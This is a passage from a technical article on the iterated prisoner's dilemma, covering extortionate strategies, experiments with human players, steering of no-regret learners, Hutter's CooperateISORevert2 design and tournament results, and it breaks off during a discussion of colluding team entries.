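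The outcome may depend on which side adapts more slowly. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated hosts playing against the organisms that live inside them. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the hosts evolved more slowly, they came to extort the organisms and took more than 90% of the benefit of cooperation on average. An extortioner that changes slowly in effect doesn't respond to the other side, so the faster side adapts to it.

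Hutter's second requirement adds a reason to refuse extortion even if the current opponent never changes its strategy. Anyone who studies a program that accepts extortion has a reason to extort it. A program known to refuse may lose points to an extortioner that doesn't back down, but it gives future opponents a reason to cooperate.

### People against extortionate programs

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which 60 biology students each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. The students were not told that their opponent was a computer or how long the game would last. One program was strongly extortionate (χ = 3), one was mildly extortionate (χ = 1.5), and the other two were generous zero-determinant strategies. The generous programs' shortfall from R was a fixed multiple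 of the human player's, so they never came out ahead. In theory, full cooperation was the best reply to all four programs.

Both extortionate programs outscored the people they played, but they earned less than the generous programs. The strong extortioner averaged 19.2 cents a round and the mild one 20.8, compared with 23.5 and 23.7 for the generous programs. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortioners and 67.7% against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortioners never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing generous programs.

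Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski interpret the refusals as costly punishment. Against the strong extortioner, a person who cooperated 10 percentage points less lost 1.1 cents a round, while the program lost 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said equality had influenced their decisions. However, people cooperated after 81.1% of the programs' cooperative moves and only 22.0% of the programs' defections. Anyone who plays roughly like tit-for-tat will end up in mutual defection with an extortioner, even without intending to punish it, so the low cooperation rate is only partial evidence of deliberate refusal.

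Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) obtained the opposite result in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* by changing two conditions. They had 256 students play against the strong extortioner or the strong generous program for 60 or 500 rounds, and told half of them that the opponent was a computer. In the 500-round games with informed players, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points and the generous program 2.26, though people cooperated at similar rates against both, 68% and 65%. In the 60-round games with informed players, the two programs earned about the same. When people didn't know that they faced a computer, the generous program did better at both lengths.

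These results fit Press and Dyson's distinction fairly well. People gave in when they knew they faced a machine and had time to discover that cooperation paid. But even then, the extortioner's average over the whole game was slightly below the 3 points per round that mutual cooperation earns. It passed that level only late in the game, averaging 3.13 in the last 60 rounds.

D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people who tried to extort succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In other games, attempts at extortion caused cooperation to break down.

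Power over the other player also helps extortionists. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group could replace a partner. Those who used this position to extort earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't, and their partners earned 16.1 instead of 22.1. An extra reward for winning has a similar effect, according to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*.

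### Unbending strategies

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed Press and Dyson's assumption by keeping the responder's strategy fixed and letting the extortioner adjust χ to maximise its own payoff. They call a responder's strategy *unbending* if the extortioner earns less the more it demands.

The strong generous program from the experiments, whose probabilities are about 1, 0.18, 1 and 0.36, is unbending. Its shortfall from 3 is always three times its opponent's. The extortioner forces one straight line between the two payoffs and the generous player forces another, so the players get the only pair of payoffs that lies on both:

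| χ | Extortioner's payoff against AllC | Extortioner's payoff against the generous player | Generous player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.71 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.38 | 1.14 |

An extortioner earns more by demanding more from AllC but less from the generous player. Whenever the extortioner does not adjust its demand, the generous player earns less than it would by always cooperating. At χ = 3, it earns 1.50 instead of 1.91. It therefore gives up some adaptiveness, which the conflict between the requirements makes unavoidable.

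A strategy can also be unbending without being designed that way. Chen and Fu found that the memory-one version of PSO Gambler, produced by an automated search for strong strategies, is unbending. Pavlov is not unbending at the standard payoffs. The extortioner earns 2.36 against Pavlov at χ = 3, and can earn more by demanding more. Pavlov becomes unbending only when T + S is less than 2P, and in such games it can outscore the extortioner.

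Whether refusal works therefore depends on who can commit to a strategy. An extortioner who doesn't adapt gains by extorting a responder who does. But if only the extortioner adapts, both players score higher with a fair split.

### Steering a player who minimises regret

Extortion is one case of a more general problem for players who learn. Many learning methods aim to minimise *regret*. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) defines a player's regret as the total that the best single move, repeated every round, would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, minus what the player earned. A method is *no-regret* if its average regret per round approaches zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

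This standard works badly in the iterated prisoner's dilemma because it treats the opponent's moves as fixed. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, a player has 300 points. Constant defection against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500, so the regret is 200. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) makes the same point with two tit-for-tat players.

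Each time a player cooperates, its regret grows by 2 points if the opponent cooperated and by 1 if the opponent defected. A no-regret learner must therefore defect in nearly every round. It does well against players who cooperate at a constant rate, which is Hutter's minimum set, but earns only about 1 point a round against tit-for-tat. Opponents can't exploit such a learner or achieve mutual cooperation with it. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok note in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (2024) that mutual defection is the only outcome that leaves neither player with regret.

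*Policy regret* compares a player's result with what another way of playing would have earned, given how the opponent would have responded. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and Marinov (2018) showed that in some settings a player who does well on either policy regret or ordinary regret must do badly on the other. For example, cooperating with tit-for-tat gives low policy regret and high ordinary regret.

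A learner that takes reactions into account can cooperate, but an opponent can then steer it. Suppose a learner plays a series of long matches. Before each match it chooses AllC or AllD, whichever would have earned more in total so far, and it can work out what either would have earned. An opponent who knows this could proceed as follows, with all payoffs given as averages per round:

1. For 100 matches, the opponent plays tit-for-tat. AllC earns 3 in each match and AllD would earn 1, so AllC builds up a lead of 200.
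2. The opponent then always defects. AllC now earns 0 and AllD would earn 1, so the lead shrinks by 1 per match. The learner keeps choosing AllC for about 200 more matches, and the opponent earns 5 in each.

Over the 300 matches, the opponent averages 4.33 and the learner 1. Yet the learner has no regret, because AllD would also have averaged 1.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied how much an opponent can gain this way. They compared its payoff with the *Stackelberg value*, the most it could earn by announcing a strategy in advance and letting the learner make the best reply. Under mild assumptions, an opponent can earn at least close to this value against any no-regret learner. If the learner has only two options, the opponent can't earn more than this value.

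In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the Stackelberg value is 1, because the best reply to any announcement is to defect. When the players choose strategies for whole matches, the value is 13/3 (about 4.33). An extortioner's payoff approaches this limit as χ grows, but the opponent in the example reaches it without using an extortionate strategy.

With three or more options, the learner can do even worse. Deng and colleagues found games in which an opponent earns more than the Stackelberg value against *mean-based* learners, which favour whichever option has earned the most so far. Many standard no-regret methods are mean-based.

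A stricter standard, *no swap regret*, prevents this additional loss. A learner meets it if, for each option, switching to a different option in all the rounds where the learner used it would not have improved the learner's average payoff in the long run. Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent facing such a learner can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run. The guarantee covers one learner facing one opponent. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) gives an example in which an opponent manipulates two such learners jointly.

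Even this stricter standard doesn't protect a learner from extortion. A learner that chooses among strategies for whole matches will learn to cooperate fully with a fixed extortioner with χ = 3, because that earns it the most. Press and Dyson found the same result in simulations with χ = 5. Their learner improved its strategy in small steps, and in every run the extortioner reached its maximum of 3.94 while the learner ended with 1.59.

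## Building a strategy that meets all three

Since no program can adapt to every memory-one opponent and still induce cooperation, Hutter aimed for one that adapts to all of them except extortioners. His program has two modes, a forgiving one for opponents who cooperate and an adaptive one for the rest. It goes back to the forgiving mode if adapting turns out badly. He built it in stages and assessed each stage as follows:

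| Strategy | Self-cooperating | Cooperation-inducing | Adaptive to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longterm TFT | Yes | Yes | – |
| CooperateISO | No | No | All memory-one strategies |
| CooperateISORevert1 | Yes | No | All memory-one strategies |
| CooperateISORevert2 | Yes | Yes | All non-extortionate memory-one strategies |

### Longterm TFT

The forgiving mode, Longterm TFT, plays tit-for-tat but forgives unprovoked defections (those that follow its own cooperation) unless they are significantly more frequent than noise would explain.

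Suppose the program has cooperated n times and the opponent has responded with d defections. An opponent who always means to cooperate would defect about np times by accident, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). The test statistic is the excess measured in standard deviations:

z = (d − np)/√(np(1 − p)).

Longterm TFT forgives as long as z is no more than 2. At 5% noise, an honest opponent defects about 5 times in 100 rounds, and the standard deviation is 2.18. The limit is therefore 5 + 2 × 2.18 = 9.36, so the program forgives up to 9 defections. The allowance shrinks as a share of rounds when the game gets longer:

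| Rounds of cooperation | Expected accidents | Most defections forgiven | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 10% |
| 100 | 5 | 9 | 9% |
| 400 | 20 | 28 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 63 | 6.3% |

An opponent who defects in 15% of rounds typically exceeds the limit after about 20 rounds, and one who defects in 10% of rounds typically does so after about 76.

Generous tit-for-tat has to forgive every opponent at the same rate, so it can't be very generous without becoming exploitable. Longterm TFT can forgive an honest partner almost every time, so two copies of it play nearly like two AllC players. They average close to 2.95 points at 5% noise, compared with 2.82 for generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/4.

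Once the opponent is over the limit, the program should copy every defection the opponent makes, including those made in response to the program's retaliation. If it forgave those, an opponent could repeat a three-round cycle of defecting twice and then cooperating while the program retaliates. The opponent would earn 5, 5 and 0, an average of 3.33 per round, and the program would average 1.67.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) also look beyond the last round in *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*. They regard memory-one strategies as mathematically convenient but incomplete.

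### How large the allowance should be

The idea of punishing only a suspiciously bad record is much older than Hutter's program. Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, applied it to offences such as leaving income off a tax return, where the authorities can't tell fraud from forgetfulness. In his model, accidents happen with probability α in each period. The authorities punish an offence only if the offender's past rate of offences exceeds

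α + √(2kα(1 − α) ln ln t / t),

where t is the number of periods so far and k is any number above 1. Rubinstein proved that this policy and never offending deliberately form an equilibrium when both sides care about long-run averages.

The margin has to shrink, but not too fast. If it stayed fixed at, say, 2 percentage points, a person could deliberately offend in an extra 1% of periods forever and almost never face punishment. With no margin, even someone who never offended deliberately would face punishment repeatedly.

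Rubinstein's margin, measured in standard deviations as Hutter does, is slightly more than √(2 ln ln t). The square root is 1.89 after 400 rounds and 2.29 after a million, and it passes Hutter's fixed value of 2 at about 1,600 rounds. Longterm TFT is therefore a little too strict for an endless game, in which an honest opponent will exceed its limit infinitely often. This does little harm in practice, because an honest opponent has only about a 3% chance of being over the limit at any given point in a long game, and further cooperation brings the opponent back under it.

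The chance of crossing the limit at some point in a game is higher, because the program runs the test every round. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies strategies that switch to permanent punishment after detecting a deviation, so a single false alarm would end cooperation for good. The paper's continuous test limits the probability of ever raising one. The test starts with a score of 1. Each round, it multiplies the score by the estimated probability of the opponent's latest move, based on the opponent's earlier moves, and divides the result by the probability of that move under the agreed behaviour. If the opponent keeps to the agreement, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

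If an opponent should cooperate 95% of the time, that test allows up to 13 defections in 100 rounds and 37 in 400, compared with Hutter's 9 and 28. It raises fewer false alarms but leaves more room for deliberate defection. Longterm TFT can use a stricter test because its punishment isn't permanent.

### CooperateISO and why it fails against a copy

Longterm TFT never learns to exploit AllC. To add this ability, CooperateISO opens with Longterm TFT while it builds a model of the opponent, then switches to ISO, which looks for the best reply to that model. Hutter wanted a program that could sustain cooperation despite noise but would adapt when an opponent didn't make cooperation worthwhile.

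Against a copy, CooperateISO falls into mutual defection for the same reason as DBS. Each copy sometimes defects by accident and the other forgives it, which leads the model to predict that defection will go unpunished. Both copies then switch to ISO and defect.

This happens early in most games. At 5% noise, a copy's first accidental defection comes after 20 rounds on average, and the chance that neither copy has made one within 40 rounds is below 2%. In Hutter's self-play simulations, CooperateISO's payoffs fell far below those of mutual cooperation.

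### Reverting after low payoffs

CooperateISORevert1 checks whether the switch to ISO has paid off. Let U_c be the program's average payoff per round while playing Longterm TFT, σ_c the standard deviation of those payoffs, and N_c the number of rounds. U_a, σ_a and N_a are the same quantities for ISO. The program returns to Longterm TFT if N_a is at least 10 and

(U_c − U_a)/√(σ_c²/N_c + σ_a²/N_a) > 2.

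This is a standard significance test for the difference between two averages.

Suppose two copies, A and B, have cooperated for 30 rounds at 5% noise. A has averaged 2.95 with a standard deviation of 0.79, and B has seen A defect once. A now switches to ISO and always defects. If there are no further slips, the game continues as follows:

1. In rounds 31 to 34, A earns 5 points a round. B forgives the first three deliberate defections, because 4 defections in 33 rounds are within the limit. The next makes 5 in 34, which is over it.
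2. From round 35, B copies A's defections and both earn 1.
3. After 15 rounds of ISO, A's average in that mode is 2.07 and the test statistic is 1.84. One round later the average is 2.00 and the statistic is 2.08, so A reverts.
4. In round 47, A cooperates while B is still copying A's last defection. A forgives this, and from round 48 both cooperate.

If B also switches to ISO in round 35, it earns 1 point a round and switches back after ten rounds. It then copies A's defections until A switches back too.

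In Hutter's simulations, payoffs fell for the first few dozen rounds and then recovered, as they did with CooperateISO. Each copy still loses about 54 points from thirty rounds of mutual defection at 5% noise, which is 0.05 a round in a 1,000-round game and 0.14 in a 400-round game.

The test works only if Longterm TFT did well before the switch. If it was already stuck in mutual defection, ISO's payoffs won't look any worse, so the test won't make the program revert. The comparison also assumes that the opponent hasn't changed. Suppose an opponent cooperates for 100 rounds and then always defects. ISO correctly defects and earns about 1.15 points a round, but this is less than Longterm TFT earned while the opponent was cooperating, so the program reverts. This mistake lowers the payoff by only about 0.05 points a round, because Longterm TFT soon defects nearly as often as ISO does.

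### Reverting when the opponent earns too much

An extortioner can still exploit CooperateISORevert1. ISO may earn more by accepting the smaller share than Longterm TFT did against the same opponent, in which case the program does not revert.

CooperateISORevert2 therefore also looks at the opponent's payoffs during ISO. If these have average U_o and standard deviation σ_o over N_o rounds, the program reverts when N_o is at least 10 and

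U_o − 2σ_o/√N_o > R.

Consider the extortioner with χ = 3 at 5% noise. If ISO cooperates fully, the extortioner averages 3.67 with a standard deviation of about 1.22. The condition then holds after about 14 rounds. Longterm TFT soon finds that the extortioner defects too often and starts copying its moves:

| Program's response to the extortioner | Program's payoff | Extortioner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
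| Accept its terms | 1.81 | 3.67 |
| Revert to Longterm TFT | 1.48 | 1.62 |

The program gives up 0.33 points a round, and the extortioner loses more than 2. An opponent who knows this does better by cooperating.

Milder extortion takes much longer to detect. Without noise, an extortioner with χ = 1.1 averages 3.08 against full cooperation, and the program needs about 100 rounds to detect it. But milder extortion also lowers the program's score less. If the program cooperates fully, each defection gives the opponent 2 points more than mutual cooperation would and the program 3 points fewer. So when the opponent averages 3.1, the program averages 2.85.

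A program might instead revert whenever the opponent is ahead, but with noise, a lead is a poor sign of extortion. Even tit-for-tat outscores a constant cooperator, by 3.04 points to 2.81 at 5% noise, and an extortioner may fall behind. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (Hao, Rong and Zhou, 2014) showed that an extortioner can still ensure that whenever the opponent's payoff rises, its own rises by more. The paper calls this *weak extortion* and shows that the conditions for it become stricter as noise increases.

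Because Hutter chose R as the limit, tit-for-tat oddly counts as extortionate at this noise level, where its average of 3.04 is above R. The program would revert against it after about 2,500 rounds. This does no harm, because Longterm TFT also cooperates with tit-for-tat and earns almost as much as the best reply.

### Checking that the program induces cooperation

To argue that CooperateISORevert2 induces cooperation, Hutter compares what an opponent can earn in each mode. While the program plays ISO, an opponent can't average more than R in the long run without making it revert. Hutter argues that the best reply to the Longterm TFT mode is tit-for-tat, the least cooperative strategy that keeps Longterm TFT cooperating.

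At low noise, the payoffs follow from the effects of single slips:

| Event | Effect on tit-for-tat's total | Effect on Longterm TFT's total |
|---|---|---|
| Longterm TFT slips and tit-for-tat retaliates | 0 + 5 − 6 = −1 | 5 + 0 − 6 = −1 |
| Tit-for-tat slips and Longterm TFT forgives | 5 − 3 = +2 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Both events together | +1 | −4 |

Each event happens with probability about p per round, so tit-for-tat earns about 3 + p and Longterm TFT earns about 3 − 4p, or 2.80 at 5% noise. Longterm TFT earns more against a copy, 2.95, because the copy forgives accidents while tit-for-tat retaliates for them. Its loss against tit-for-tat is still proportional to the noise, as required.

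Tit-for-tat seems to be the best reply to Longterm TFT in the long run. An opponent can retaliate for Longterm TFT's slips without being punished, because Longterm TFT counts only unprovoked defections. An opponent that never retaliated would earn 3 − p per round. Deliberate unprovoked defections gain 2 points each, but the number that Longterm TFT forgives grows only with the square root of the game's length, so the gain per round shrinks towards zero. An opponent that exceeds the limit faces ordinary tit-for-tat, against which it can earn at most 2.81 per round at 5% noise.

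However, the opponent prefers Longterm TFT by only p points a round, which is 0.01 at 1% noise. This preference also depends on the payoffs, because tit-for-tat earns R + (S + 2T − 3R)p, which is more than R at the standard payoffs only because T is above 4.5. If T were 4, tit-for-tat would earn 3 − p, and an opponent who could hold its average at exactly 3 against ISO would prefer to do that. Hutter's proof wouldn't cover this case, because the extortion test limits the opponent's payoff but guarantees nothing about the program's.

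### What an opponent gains by timing its moves

The proof covers each mode's long-run behaviour separately. But an opponent could behave well until it has built up trust, or try to move the program between modes at times that suit the opponent.

Against Longterm TFT, an opponent with an average record can save its allowance and use it all at once. At 5% noise it gains the following:

| Rounds so far | Deliberate defections forgiven in a row | Opponent's gain per round of the game so far |
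|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 45 | 0.01 |

The program loses 3 points from each of these defections, one and a half times what the opponent gains. The loss still becomes negligible in a very long game.

Capitaine and colleagues identify the same weakness in their continuous test, where a player can build up a good record and then deviate without being detected quickly. As an alternative, they divide the game into fixed-length blocks and judge each block separately. For Longterm TFT, this would prevent long bursts of defection, but it would also renew the allowance in every block, which is Rubinstein's problem with a fixed margin. With 100-round blocks at 5% noise, an opponent could add about four deliberate defections to each block and gain 0.08 points a round forever.

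Moving the program between modes could be more profitable. Suppose the program can return to ISO after reverting, and each time starts a new record of the opponent's payoffs. An opponent could then extort it for 14 rounds, make it revert, cooperate for 36 rounds, and somehow induce it to switch to ISO again. If ISO cooperates fully during each period of extortion, the averages at 5% noise are:

- Opponent: (14 × 3.67 + 36 × 3.05)/50 = 3.22
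- Program: (14 × 1.81 + 36 × 2.80)/50 = 2.52

The program's loss would not shrink in proportion to the noise, because even without noise, ten rounds of extortion in every fifty would leave it with about 2.78 per round. The opponent may find it hard to trigger the switch that regularly, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

A designer can prevent this by making the return to Longterm TFT final. This limits the opponent to a single period of extortion, but it also means that one false alarm ends adaptation for the rest of the game. Alternatively, the designer can keep a single record of the opponent's payoffs across all periods of ISO. An opponent could still earn less in one period to earn more in another, but it would gain nothing overall, because the record measures points rather than good behaviour.

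### Noise levels, cutoffs and finite games

Longterm TFT has to be set for a particular noise level, and underestimating the noise does more harm than overestimating it. If the program is set for 5% but the true rate is 10%, an honest opponent defects about 40 times in 400 rounds, well over the limit of 28. Two copies would then play ordinary tit-for-tat and average 2.25 points a round instead of about 2.89. Even a true rate of 6% would push an honest opponent over the limit after about 1,900 rounds. If the true rate is only 1%, an opponent can deliberately defect in another 4% of rounds, which lowers the program's score by about 0.12 points a round.

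The program can estimate the noise rate by comparing the moves it chose with the moves it actually played. After 400 rounds at 5% noise, this estimate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The estimate helps only if both players make errors at the same rate.

The extortion test also requires the program to see the moves correctly, since it calculates the opponent's payoffs from them. In the model that Hao and colleagues use, each player receives a private and sometimes mistaken signal of the other's move, and the player's own payoff depends on that signal. The program couldn't observe the opponent's payoffs in such a game and would have to estimate them.

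Hutter did not tune the cutoffs of 2 standard deviations and ten rounds. Higher values would reduce false alarms but prolong extortion and mutual defection between copies. The best values therefore depend on the length of the game and the likely opponents.

Hutter's claim that ISO is adaptive is weaker than his claim that it induces cooperation. ISO's model can represent any memory-one opponent, but he gives no guarantee about how quickly or reliably ISO learns in a real game. At 1% noise, ISO first defects by accident after about 100 rounds on average. If it needs such accidents to discover that AllC never retaliates, it loses about 200 points through the delay, or 0.5 points per round in a 400-round game.

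*Learning Against Opponents with Bounded Memory* (Powers and Shoham, 2005) presents an algorithm with stronger guarantees. Against opponents with limited memory, its payoff is provably within a chosen margin of the best reply's. It also guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent and performs well against itself. However, a minimum payoff protects a program less than inducing cooperation does, because the program can reach that minimum while accepting an extortioner's terms.

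### Diagnosing faults from play logs

Records of individual games help to locate a fault if they show the current mode, the intended and actual moves, and the test statistics. These are the most likely causes of common problems:

| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | What to check or change |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies in Longterm TFT take turns defecting for long periods | The assumed noise level is too low | Compare it with the program's own rate of slips |
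| The program retaliates for a single defection in the first three rounds | The z test has too little data; at 5% noise, one defection in three rounds gives z = 2.25 | Require a minimum number of rounds before retaliating |
| Two copies defect for a few dozen rounds and then recover | The low-payoff test is working as intended | Require more evidence before switching to ISO if games are short |
| Two copies defect and never recover | Longterm TFT was already earning little before the switch | Compare ISO's payoffs with those expected from mutual cooperation |
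| Two copies break down and recover repeatedly | After each recovery, ISO again mistakes forgiveness for weakness | Make reverting final, or require more evidence for each new switch |
| The program alternates against a generous reciprocator | ISO has relied on one or two forgiven slips | Give ISO's starting assumptions more weight |
| The program cooperates in ISO while the opponent earns well over 3 | The extortion test has too little data or loses it when the mode changes | Keep one record across all periods of ISO |
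| The program forgives a burst of defections late in a long game | The opponent is using up its allowance | Add a separate limit for recent rounds |

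## How well-known strategies score, and how they rank in tournaments

By Hutter's own assessment, CooperateISORevert2 is the only strategy that meets all three requirements, if extortioners don't count. Some of its rivals have won tournaments, and comparing them shows how much a good ranking depends on meeting the requirements.

### The scorecard

An asterisk marks an entry that comes from applying the three tests at the standard payoffs. The other entries are Hutter's. "No" in the last column means the strategy does badly even against some players who cooperate at a constant rate.

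| Strategy | Self-cooperating | Cooperation-inducing | Adaptive to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | Yes* | No* | No* |
| AllD | No* | No* | Players who cooperate at a constant rate* |
| Grim (four-number version) | No* | No* | No* |
| Extortioner (χ = 3) | No* | Yes, and earns more than R* | No* |
| Tit-for-tat, Omega tit-for-tat | No | Yes | No |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | Yes | No* | No |
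| Contrite tit-for-tat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pavlov | Yes | No | No |
| DBS | No | No | All memory-one strategies |
| IP₀ | Yes | No | All memory-one strategies |
| Longterm TFT | Yes | Yes | No |
| ISO, CooperateISO | No | No | All memory-one strategies |
| CooperateISORevert1 | Yes | No | All memory-one strategies |
| CooperateISORevert2 | Yes | Yes | All non-extortionate memory-one strategies |

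Hutter gives generous tit-for-tat a single set of marks, but whether it induces cooperation depends on g.

Hutter's mark against DBS for self-cooperation may also depend on the version he used. Au (2006) reports in *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance* that the best version of DBS in the 2005 contest scored about 580 points in 200-round games against its sister versions. That is 2.9 points a round at 10% noise, as much as two AllC players would each earn. This shows that DBS can cooperate with similar versions of itself for 200 rounds, but the sister versions were not exact copies, and the contest programs looked much further ahead than the library version Hutter used.

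### The classic strategies in a small field

Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, provide a useful comparison of the classic strategies. They ran a round robin of 18 programs 1,000 times, with 200 rounds per game, both without noise and with 10% noise. Six of the 18 got these scores per round:

| Strategy | Score without noise | Rank | Score at 10% noise | Rank |
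|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 2.77 | 3 | 2.30 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.65 | 4 | 2.25 | 6 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 2.59 | 6 | 2.20 | 9 |
| Pavlov | 2.39 | 9 | 2.14 | 14 |
| AllC | 2.33 | 10 | 2.04 | 18 |
| AllD | 2.18 | 15 | 2.28 | 5 |

With noise, the three strategies in this table that cooperate well with their own copies rank below the three that don't. The choice of opponents explains much of this. Six of the 18 programs (AllC, AllD, a random player and three that repeat a fixed pattern) ignore the other player's moves, so defection is the best reply to them. Noise also disrupts cooperation among the remaining programs, so AllD gives up less by never cooperating.

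However, AllD would lose its lead over generous tit-for-tat if each strategy replaced about 6% of its games with games against its own copy. At 10% noise, two copies of AllD earn 1.29 each, while two copies of generous tit-for-tat earn 2.74 each.

### Tit-for-tat in Axelrod's second tournament

Tit-for-tat owes much of its reputation to winning both of Axelrod's tournaments. Knight and colleagues reran the second one 25,000 times with the original programs, and tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. It plays much like tit-for-tat but tries to end alternating or mutual defection, and every 25 moves it checks whether the opponent seems random or hostile. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so Borufsen's program could quite easily have won.

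The field suited tit-for-tat. Programs cooperated in 75% of moves on average, and the leading programs cooperated almost perfectly with one another. Knight and colleagues then tested what would have happened if Axelrod had received more entries, by adding every possible combination of up to four programs from a pool of 209:

| Programs added | Share of tournaments that tit-for-tat won |
|---|---|
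| 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 4 | 75% |

These percentages come from nearly 79 million combinations, but the combinations all reuse results from one large set of matches. They show that a few new programs rarely displace tit-for-tat when the original 63 make up most of the field.

Larger changes to the tournament displace tit-for-tat. When Knight and colleagues added the entrants of a later tournament that featured zero-determinant strategies, tit-for-tat came fourth, behind two generous strategies and Borufsen's program. In a field of 272 programs, Borufsen's program came 16th and tit-for-tat ranked below it. With 1% noise in the original field, Borufsen's program fell to tenth and tit-for-tat again finished below it.

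A few opponents can largely determine the ranking. Axelrod found that a program's scores against five of the entrants predicted its overall score. In the reruns, scores against the same five still accounted for about 96% of the variation in overall scores.

### Trained strategies and larger fields

In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) entered programs they had trained to score highly. Most of the training used an evolutionary algorithm, which tested 40 versions of a program against a large collection of opponents, kept the best ten, and altered and combined them to produce new versions. It repeated this for up to 500 generations.

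They then ran tournaments of 176 strategies, repeating each tournament 50,000 times. Without noise, trained programs took the first 11 places and DBS came 12th. The winner, a lookup table that chose each move based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two, averaged 2.96 points a round, and DBS averaged 2.86. Tit-for-tat never won a repetition. At 5% noise, DBS came first with 2.57, ahead of a trained neural network with 2.53, and won at least three-quarters of the repetitions.

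The trained programs had an advantage because they had trained against many of their opponents. The best programs never defected first and cooperated with other strong programs, but quickly punished weaker ones that defected. AllD typically outscored its opponent in 162 of its 175 matches without noise, but it was not among the top 15 by average score.

Glynatsi and colleagues drew the entrants at random, so that their results would depend less on one particular field. They ran 45,600 tournaments with between 3 and 195 strategies each, and compared strategies by their median rank as a fraction of the field. In the roughly 1,150 tournaments with fixed match lengths and noise of up to 10%, DBS had a median of 0, which shows that it won at least half of those it entered, though Glynatsi and colleagues say it won all of them. It came 13th in tournaments without noise. Tit-for-tat did not reach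 the top 15 in any type of tournament.

The study also found that strategies that cooperated more tended to rank higher in tournaments without noise and lower in tournaments with noise. Cooperating after mutual defection was associated with a poor rank in every type of tournament. This counts against Pavlov, which uses that move to restore cooperation with its own copy after an error.

Winners typically cooperated about as often as the average entrant in their tournament. That rate depends on who else enters, so a designer can't simply copy it. Zero-determinant strategies, many of which try to exploit strong and weak opponents alike, did poorly.

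Some programs ranked high because of features of the contest. Two that knew the match length and always defected in the last two rounds came fourth and fifth in the noisy tournaments.

### Hutter's own evaluation

Hutter tested his programs against all 239 strategies in a later version of the Axelrod library. Each program played five games of 400 rounds against every opponent, at noise levels of 0%, 1%, 5% and 10%. He told his programs the noise level in advance.

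CooperateISO outscored every earlier strategy at all four noise levels. Among the earlier strategies, the trained lookup table scored highest without noise, and DBS scored highest at the other three levels. Harper and colleagues found that DBS, with its default settings, did not win at 1% noise, so its lead over the other earlier strategies at that level may depend on its settings or on which strategies are in the tournament.

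The separate results for CooperateISO's two parts, ISO and Longterm TFT, help to distinguish the effects of the three properties. ISO is adaptive but has neither of the other properties, and it outscored DBS. Longterm TFT has the other two properties but isn't adaptive. It outscored generous and contrite tit-for-tat but scored well below the best programs. CooperateISO scored higher than either part. Its advantage over ISO was greatest at low noise, where starting with Longterm TFT preserved much more cooperation.

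Making the program self-cooperating and cooperation-inducing then lowered its score by an amount Hutter calls small, and CooperateISORevert2 still outscored the best earlier strategy at every noise level. The rule against extortion should also reduce the score only slightly in such a field. Refusing an extortioner's terms loses 0.33 points a round at χ = 3 and 5% noise, so even ten such extortioners among the 239 opponents would lower the average by only about 0.014.

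A designer looking only at these scores would choose CooperateISO, which fails two of the three requirements, over CooperateISORevert2, which meets them all.

### How teams of entries gamed the 2004 and 2005 contests

The contests held for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work allowed entrants to submit several programs. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its team had won with programs that could recognise one another and collude despite the noise.

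The team had one leader and many helpers, which recognised one another by a handshake. According to Rogers and colleagues, who designed the team, the helpers let the leader exploit them and defected against outsiders. Helpers cooperated with each other and ignored accidental defections. The leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders.

The helpers also checked for programs that sent the right signal but then behaved differently. The leader had its own signal so that a rival could not learn it by playing against the helpers.

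The team used error-correcting codes to cope with noise. These codes add extra moves to a message so the receiver can work out what the sender meant. The team's 2005 code used 15 moves to send five bits. At 10% noise, all 15 moves come out as intended only 21% of the time. But the code can correct up to three wrong moves, so a teammate can read the message about 94% of the time.

A team didn't have to be large to win. Rogers and colleagues added teams of different sizes to their field of 18 programs at 10% noise:

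| Team size | Leader's score | Helpers' average score | Best rival's score | Tournaments won by the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.34 | 2.22 | 2.35 | 48% |
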